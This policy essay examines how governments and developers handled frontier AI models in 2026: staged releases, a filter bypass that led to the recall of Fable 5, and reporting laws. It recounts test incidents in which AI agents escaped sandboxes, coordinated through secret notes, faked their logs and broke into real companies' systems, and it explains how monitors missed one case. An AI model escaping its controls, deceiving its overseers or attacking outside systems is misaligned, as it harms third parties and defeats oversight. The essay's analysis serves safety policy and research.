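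The simulation might have caught the flattery of April 2025, which was common enough to appear in a small sample. But flattery is not one of the 20 categories, so catching it would have depended on the automated search for new problems. That search has had one success, when Williams and colleagues ran it retrospectively on replayed conversations and it found calculator hacking, which had first appeared with GPT-5.1.

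Deliberate misuse is probably the largest gap. People who want help with a cyberattack ask for what they think a model can do, so conversations with a weaker model will contain few of the requests that a stronger one could fulfil. They will also rephrase a request until it works, and replaying someone else's message can't reproduce that. Concern about such misuse was a large part of the reason for Anthropic's staged release of Mythos Preview in 2026. People planning a crime also have good reason to stay out of the records OpenAI used, which exclude business customers, software developers who reach the model through their own programs, temporary chats, and everyone who has refused to let the company use their data.

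## Mythos Preview and Fable 5: staged release, recall and return

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the two middle sizes in May and August and the largest in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model. Readers found the largest version's text only slightly more convincing than that of the next size down. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detection software recognised about 95% of the largest version's output. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was weak reassurance, because anyone could download the published versions and use them where OpenAI couldn't see. Two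 computer scientists had built and published their own copy of the largest version in August, so holding it back had delayed access by about six months.

### What Project Glasswing found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people (Anthropic, 2026). It staged the release by limiting who could use the model. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so they could repair important software before attackers had anything as capable. It didn't publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

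By 22 May 2026, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain.

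| Open-source flaws, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, people had checked | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real | 1,587 (91%) |
| Of those checked, real and high or critical | 1,094 (62%) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | About 530 |
| Of those reported, repaired | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking, which gave Anthropic an error rate. The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it overstated the severity in more than a third of cases. If the checked flaws are typical, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious. The FDA never had an error rate for its ephedra reports.

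Repairs went much more slowly, and by late May maintainers had fixed about one in seven of the serious open-source flaws reported to them. Anthropic notes that most of the reports were recent and that it probably missed some repairs, but it also accepts that the volunteer maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A limited release helps defenders only if they can repair flaws during the head start it gives them.

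This first stage showed that the model could do dangerous things, and nobody was attacked in the process. It showed much less about whether Anthropic could safely release the model to the public, because the partners had no wish to break into other people's systems and were using the model for work that a public version would have to refuse.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a public release. Anthropic released a public version a week later.

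### Fable 5 and its filters

On 9 June Anthropic launched two products built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, screened what people asked Fable 5 and what it answered. When they detected a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, replied instead.

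Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a harmful request would get through only if it looked very innocent. It called this a safety margin and made it wider than for any earlier model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, an Anthropic executive, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

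The company had also doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch, which may explain how it went from having no adequate safeguards to a public release in a week. The evidence that the safeguards were adequate came from red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total on this testing, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help.

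Anthropic expected people to find narrow ways around the filters, and probably a universal one eventually, and planned to spot misuse quickly by monitoring. To do this, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, a form of active surveillance that some disliked.

### Offline after three days

Amazon's security researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its filters. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and within about a day the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had written to Anthropic.

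The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. From then on, Anthropic needed an export licence to provide either model to any foreign national, including its own employees and people living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

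On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which gives no figure for the increase.

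A 99% block rate is weaker than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic answers that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring should notice a long run of blocked requests. The figure also covers only the method Amazon reported, so it provides little information about the next one.

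### A hazard found quickly, or an overreaction

The recall can be seen as a success for post-market oversight. Within three days of launch, an outside team found a hole that thousands of hours of testing had not closed. The team's employer, Amazon, told officials who had the power to act, and they acted before anyone reported an injury. Amazon had reasons to look closely, since it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and was a Glasswing partner.

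Anthropic regards the recall as an overreaction to a minor finding. It gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the one demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, its small, cheap model. This test is similar to checking a background rate. If attackers could already get the same help elsewhere, Fable 5 added no danger by providing it. Anthropic also says the bypass unlocked only routine defensive work, which the filters had been blocking as a safety margin. On this view, the government took Fable 5 away from hundreds of millions of people, and Mythos 5 away from security teams, with no benefit.

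The published evidence favours Anthropic's reading, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. The company says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Rasser points out that the technical details are still unclear, and so is whether any third party validated Amazon's claims. Even a harmless result can be a warning, because someone who gets past part of a filter may be able to get past more of it. On 12 June, officials couldn't know whether Amazon's method would lead to anything worse.

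Officials could still have learned a good deal over a weekend by running the same requests through other public models, which was the most important comparison and an inexpensive one. As a precaution in the meantime, they could have asked Anthropic to tighten the filter or suspend the relevant kind of work, both of which were more targeted than export controls.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how bad a bypass must be to justify a recall. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four measures:

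- how much capability it adds beyond tools that people already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

SecurityBrief UK reports that the resulting scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure, regardless of its other scores. The scale would be more persuasive if someone other than the developers applied it, because a developer can keep selling its product if the score is low.

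### Executive Order 14409

A week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump signed an order setting up a review of models like it (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The government was already testing some models under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which had taken part since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

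Under the order, agencies had 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The government's access therefore comes before even the first limited stage of release.

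The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. It covers only cyber capabilities, so the NSA's test wouldn't have looked for the flattery or emotional dependence that GPT-4o encouraged.

Commerce imposed the June controls under a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Rasser calls the legal basis unsettled, because when a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June.

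### GPT-5.6's limited preview

OpenAI came under the new system two weeks after Fable 5 went offline. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

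OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the largest model in the series, explains that one aim of those 13 days was to learn whether the filters blocked or delayed legitimate users too often. Trusted partners are a good test of this because they do a lot of legitimate work and will complain when something stops it, but their use reveals little about whether the filters stop criminals.

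OpenAI complied with the arrangement but said this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and the people defending computer systems.

### A framework that nobody can read

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it. Most of what is publicly known comes from people who attended briefings, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible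 to the release version.

That last request is sensible, because a review of an early version can miss whatever later training adds. The request also means the government sees the model when the developer is most eager to launch.

In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects that a country can't regulate its most important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may also share their models with foreign governments.

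Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to score badly on them. There seems to be less reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing partners. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether a model that passed was safe or merely out of scope.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director helps set the threshold and then decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria for trusted partners.

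### Should a release need approval?

Some critics on the left and right think the United States already has an approval system. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that after the Fable 5 recall no developer could safely refuse a government request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as involuntary licensing in practice, and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence. If these critics are right, the choice is whether the approval system should have published rules.

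Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of frontier models and have emergency powers milder than a shutdown. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic, while protesting the recall, said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

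Another argument for a legal requirement is that AI developers can stop cooperating with testers, whereas a drug company can't decide to skip the FDA for one product. In September Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested earlier models during development. Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that testers who get a model later can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix them before launch.

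Recalling a model cannot undo some harms, such as an attacker's destruction of a hospital's records. By the economists' reasoning about costly reversals, these harms are a reason for more testing before release.

Opponents worry mainly about who would hold the power. The James Madison Institute argues that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool, and that voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before release would give the government enough warning without a new law. Events in 2026 give some support to the concern about political use. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models, and some people saw the June recall as retaliation. Conner imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a powerful model before an election. Rasser replies that the status quo is already open to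 such abuse, since one company's unvalidated claim took a competitor's product off the market. An agency with published procedures would at least leave a record a court could examine.

Setting the standard for approval is a harder problem. The UK government's summary of two years of work by its AI Security Institute says that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they examined. A regulator that refused any model with a known bypass would therefore approve nothing, and Anthropic warned that applying the reasoning behind the June recall would halt new releases across the industry. Drug regulators can weigh harm against benefit because trials measure both. Nobody yet has a comparable measure of how much a model helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

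Delay has drawbacks too. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A 30-day review would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead while defenders without access waited. That is short compared with the years a drug trial takes, but the delay would recur with every new model.

Just Security points out that the president couldn't create mandatory licensing by executive order alone, because it would need authority from Congress.

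The Fable 5 case is fairly weak evidence for a veto before release. American and British officials had both tested the safeguards, and Amazon still found a bypass afterwards, so a formal approval process might well have had the same result. The case is much stronger evidence that the government needs better powers after release: an agreed scale of severity, a quick way to check a claim, and remedies between doing nothing and switching a model off worldwide.

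### How large a stage has to be

A limited release stage works well for finding faults that occur at random. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, then by the rule of three, 300,000 conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If they included none, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. Project Glasswing had about 200 organisations after its June expansion. A group of that size would hold 300,000 conversations in 30 days if each organisation held 50 a day.

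| Fault occurs in | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of at least one | If reviewers notice one fault in ten | Faults per day in 100 million public conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 million | 10 |

The same 200 organisations would need about eight years to hold the 30 million conversations required for the rarest fault in the table, while the public would need a few hours. Open release therefore exposes rare faults much sooner, provided that someone recognises them. The calculation also depends on the organisations using the model as the public will. Engineers looking for flaws in code will seldom have conversations like those of a lonely teenager asking for advice, however many they hold.

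The calculation doesn't hold for skilled attackers, because they don't send random requests. A bypass may depend on wording that no ordinary user would type, so it could be absent from 300,000 conversations, or 300 million, and still work every time for someone who knows it. Deployment simulation could miss it too, because it replays ordinary users' messages. Once one person finds the bypass, others can copy it, and the failure rate can go from zero to whatever attackers want in a day.

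The useful measure of resistance to attackers is the skilled effort a bypass takes. Suppose red-teamers spend 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and find none. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident only that finding one takes more than 1,000 hours on average. A thousand equally skilled people could put in that much work in an hour. The estimate is also too optimistic if the attackers are more skilled than the testers or know something the testers didn't.

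A stage meant to reveal misuse needs people whose job is to attack the model, and a record of how long their attacks took. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI used computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a channel through which outside security researchers could report bypasses. Developers probably learn more about attackers from these measures than from adding another hundred friendly companies to a preview.

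### What a developer can take back

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in a day because every user reached it through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. It could then put a new filter in front of the same model and restore access. But it couldn't retrieve what people had obtained in the first three days, such as a list of flaws in somebody's software.

Published model weights can't be recalled. A developer can remove the official copy, but downloaded copies keep working, and their owners can strip out the safeguards. OpenAI therefore couldn't undo any stage of GPT-2's release and could only decide whether to publish the next size.

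The economists' models therefore imply that open models need more evidence before release, but the American framework reviews closed models and leaves out open ones. According to Axios, it also disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. One practical defence is that the most capable models have been closed, so new dangers appear there first. An American review also couldn't stop a foreign company from publishing its weights. But Anthropic itself forecast that models like Mythos would soon be common, and that companies might release them without safeguards. If one of those companies publishes the weights, only a review before release can change what happens next.

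Open publication can help outside researchers find faults in a model faster. Anyone can examine a published model without its maker's permission, whereas Britain's testers had to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos 5.1 and didn't get it before launch. But outside researchers can't see what people are doing with copies of a published model, and when they report a dangerous fault, nobody can repair every copy.

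## Reporting laws for AI incidents, and accidents before release

Before 2026, no American law specifically required the developer of a frontier model to tell the government when the model had caused serious harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required this since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and the European Union's rules began to apply in August 2025. All of these rules require roughly the same of AI developers as Congress required of supplement makers in 2006. But in the summer of 2026, several models that were still being tested broke into real companies' computers, and a California official said that SB 53 did not cover the best-known case.

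### What developers must report

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts four things as critical safety incidents:

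- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

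An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The public will see very little of these reports because California exempts them from its public records law. The first official figures will come from a yearly report with anonymised totals, which the emergency office must send to the legislature and the governor starting on 1 January 2027.

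New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department must produce a yearly report from 2028. Large developers will pay for the office through fees, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

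Illinois also chose 72 hours. Unlike the other two states, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines that depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The Act also requires officials to keep companies' confidential information secret.

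| Rules | In force | Deadline for a first report | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

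### What the reports will leave out

California's definition is clear about injuries but, unlike the American rules for medical devices, omits most near misses. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The deception clause requires a judgement about catastrophic risk, on which reasonable people could easily disagree.

The reports will also lack a denominator for calculating incident rates, such as the number of conversations or test runs the model had. A California report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. IRMI gives the same list for New York. Because California's yearly totals will be anonymous, outsiders won't be able to work out the rates themselves.

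People other than the developer can report in both California and New York. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that accepts confidential reports from anyone. Under the statute, staff must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The public won't know about an accident inside a company, so employees matter most in those cases. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who found a break-in while reading logs would probably not qualify.

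California officials have little power to act on what they learn. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a "large" developer, which the law defines as one with more than $500 million. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The European Commission has more power because it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

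California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, but a regulator can't enforce commitments that the framework leaves out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. Companies may have improved their frameworks since.

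### Break-ins during testing

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Pho (2026), in Mission Local's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, gives details from an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI was running many AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and about 1,200 of them found a message board where agents had left one another secret notes. About 700 joined the attack, which aimed to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. On 20 July, according to KQED, OpenAI had reported pausing another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub,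 a site for sharing code.

Anthropic then searched its own records. It described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, and a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) in September. In all four, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret information. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

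| Model | What it did to real systems | When, in 2026 | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | January | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and reached several hundred rows of live data | April or later | 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used one security firm's leaked credentials to enter its database | April or later | 24 July |
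| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped on concluding that it was real | April or later | 24 July |

Other developers had similar accidents. In August, CNN reported that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, and in September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies. Both developers confirmed the incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Staff had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

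California law did not clearly require any of this to be reported. Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI break-in "did not meet the threshold". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says the same of the summer's other escapes. The Institute for Law & AI considers the Hugging Face case "far from clear" under all three state laws. Agents that fake their own logs do seem to be deceiving their developer, and the test was not designed to make them do this, so the argument would be about whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. Anthropic's cases appear to fall outside the law, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

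The European code is a better fit for a break-in that injures nobody, because it sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and it is less clear how they apply to a test version that no customer has used.

### Up to seven months to notice

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day had found the three incidents, the earliest from April. The search missed the January incident. Staff found that one in August, about seven months after it happened, while gathering transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation.

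Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not detected anything. Mythos 5 had uploaded its package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, where automatic security checks removed it within an hour. The checks treated it as ordinary malware, however, and nobody seems to have traced it to a test at an AI company until Anthropic did.

Anthropic already had the evidence because it keeps transcripts of its tests, but it writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally checked only a sample of them afterwards. The four incidents involved seven runs, so a random check of 1% of transcripts would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of those runs, and a check of 10% about a 52% chance. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, using simple searches to pick out 9.2 million for Claude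 to review, and found nothing else as serious.

California's deadline would not have made Anthropic look sooner, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Metabolife had no duty to systematically read the thousands of complaints in its files, and AI developers are in much the same position with their logs. The economists' argument about firms that gain nothing from looking for harm also applies here, although Anthropic looked voluntarily and published what it found.

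### What the tests revealed, and who bore the risk

Anthropic learned things from these accidents that its planned tests had not shown. In July it described the three incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had treated the real internet as part of the exercise in their written reasoning. By September it attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning that the models explained away evidence that their targets were real and kept pursuing the task when it could do harm.

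The change came from experiments on the transcripts. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said so in its reasoning for only about 1% during the original run. The researchers also restarted the run from earlier points after adding evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that the target might be real, but its actions hardly changed. Only a blunt statement that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package as planned. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next step, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

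Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and customers already had Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 by the time anyone read the transcripts. An official deciding whether to approve those models would have had the same unread transcripts. Merck and the FDA were in a similar position with rofecoxib, when much of the evidence existed but nobody had put it together.

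The company now tests for this directly. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might attack a real company less often.

Testing exposed these hazards before sale, but it still harmed outsiders. Drug trials also injure people, but the participants have agreed to take part and staff monitor them on a schedule. The companies that Claude broke into had not agreed to any testing. A strict approval system could cause more of these incidents by requiring more tests. Six of Anthropic's original 141,006 runs attacked real systems, and at that rate another million runs set up the same way would produce about 40 more such runs. This estimate assumes the same faulty connection, and Anthropic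 believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Isolation might not have stopped OpenAI's models, which broke out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

After thalidomide, the United States dealt with a similar problem by regulating drug trials as well as sales. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of practices Anthropic now asks of organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers should cut off internet access by default, check the isolation before each evaluation, state which systems are off limits, and run a monitor that can end the test. The rules are sensible, but so far they bind only Anthropic's partners.

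### Models that never go on sale

A developer can use a model for months without releasing it, for example to write code, run experiments or help train the next model. Neither a rule that blocks release nor a regulator's monitoring of the market covers this internal use.

In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models much stronger than their public ones and had struggled to contain them in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees doubted that these models could be released safely, and some were discussing whether future models should stay inside the company. OpenAI said that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. One of the summer's four incidents supports this, since it involved a research model that the company had never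 released.

An AI model can be used heavily inside a company before release. A drug firm gives a new medicine to a few thousand people before approval, whereas Anthropic's internal records ran to hundreds of millions of transcripts. With that much use, even very rare behaviour will appear before release, and a developer that reads its logs can find it. But heavy internal use can also cause rare harms, and the internal model may have fewer safeguards than the public version.

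California's law provides some oversight of AI use inside companies. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Drug and supplement laws would not suggest even this much for a product that nobody sells. But developers write the summaries themselves, and the law limits access among officials to those who need to know. The summaries are also forecasts of risk, so they would not include a break-in that nobody had noticed.

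### Proposals to watch more

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems (Fortune, 2026). This would close the largest gap in the law, because a reporting requirement does little if developers don't have to look for incidents.

In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations, which came out on 18 November. Under them, the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, widen incident reporting, and be able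 to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input. Most of the recommendations would need new legislation.

The announcement refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. The cases described above number about a dozen, depending on whether one counts tests, runs or victims. Nobody can say whether the governor's figure is right until someone settles on a definition and collects reports under it. In *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues see generating such evidence as the main purpose of SB 53, and they list how to sort incident reports among the choices California still has to make. One member of their writing group has since joined the emergency office, and another has joined Anthropic.

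Lowering the reporting threshold would probably help most. American pilots can report near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, with some protection from penalties. A similar system for AI could collect reports of break-ins that injured nobody, along with how many test runs it took to produce them. The drawback is that there would be more reports to read, many of them trivial, and a small state office could end up like the FDA in the ephedra years, with many weak reports and no means of following them up.

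Privacy is a weaker objection to monitoring tests than to monitoring customers. Test transcripts contain few people's private affairs, though staff may dislike having a monitor read what they do with internal models. Searching customers' conversations for signs of delusion or planned crime means that software, and sometimes a person, reads messages people thought were private. Regulators could limit the intrusion by asking companies for the rates of such conversations rather than the messages themselves, provided an auditor could check how the companies counted them.

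Monitoring is also expensive, and computing may be the smaller part of the expense. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks while it built new monitors. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed genuine warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. Smaller developers would find such work harder to afford, and a large company that already does it would gain if the law required it of rivals. Basing the duty on revenue, as the three state laws do for many of their requirements, would solve part of this problem but miss a small company with a very capable model.

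Developers can fairly say that full transcripts would give away trade secrets or help attackers. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript but held back others to protect the organisations its models attacked. Its agreement with METR is a possible compromise, since METR's investigators can see a wide range of transcripts and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with them. The agreement is voluntary and initially runs for eight weeks. Newsom has told state agencies to speed up work on two recent laws that could make such access more routine. One sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

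Even a company that monitors everything can miss incidents. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the break-ins. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Using monitors during training also risks teaching the model to evade them, and Anthropic says it modified its training monitor to avoid encouraging this.
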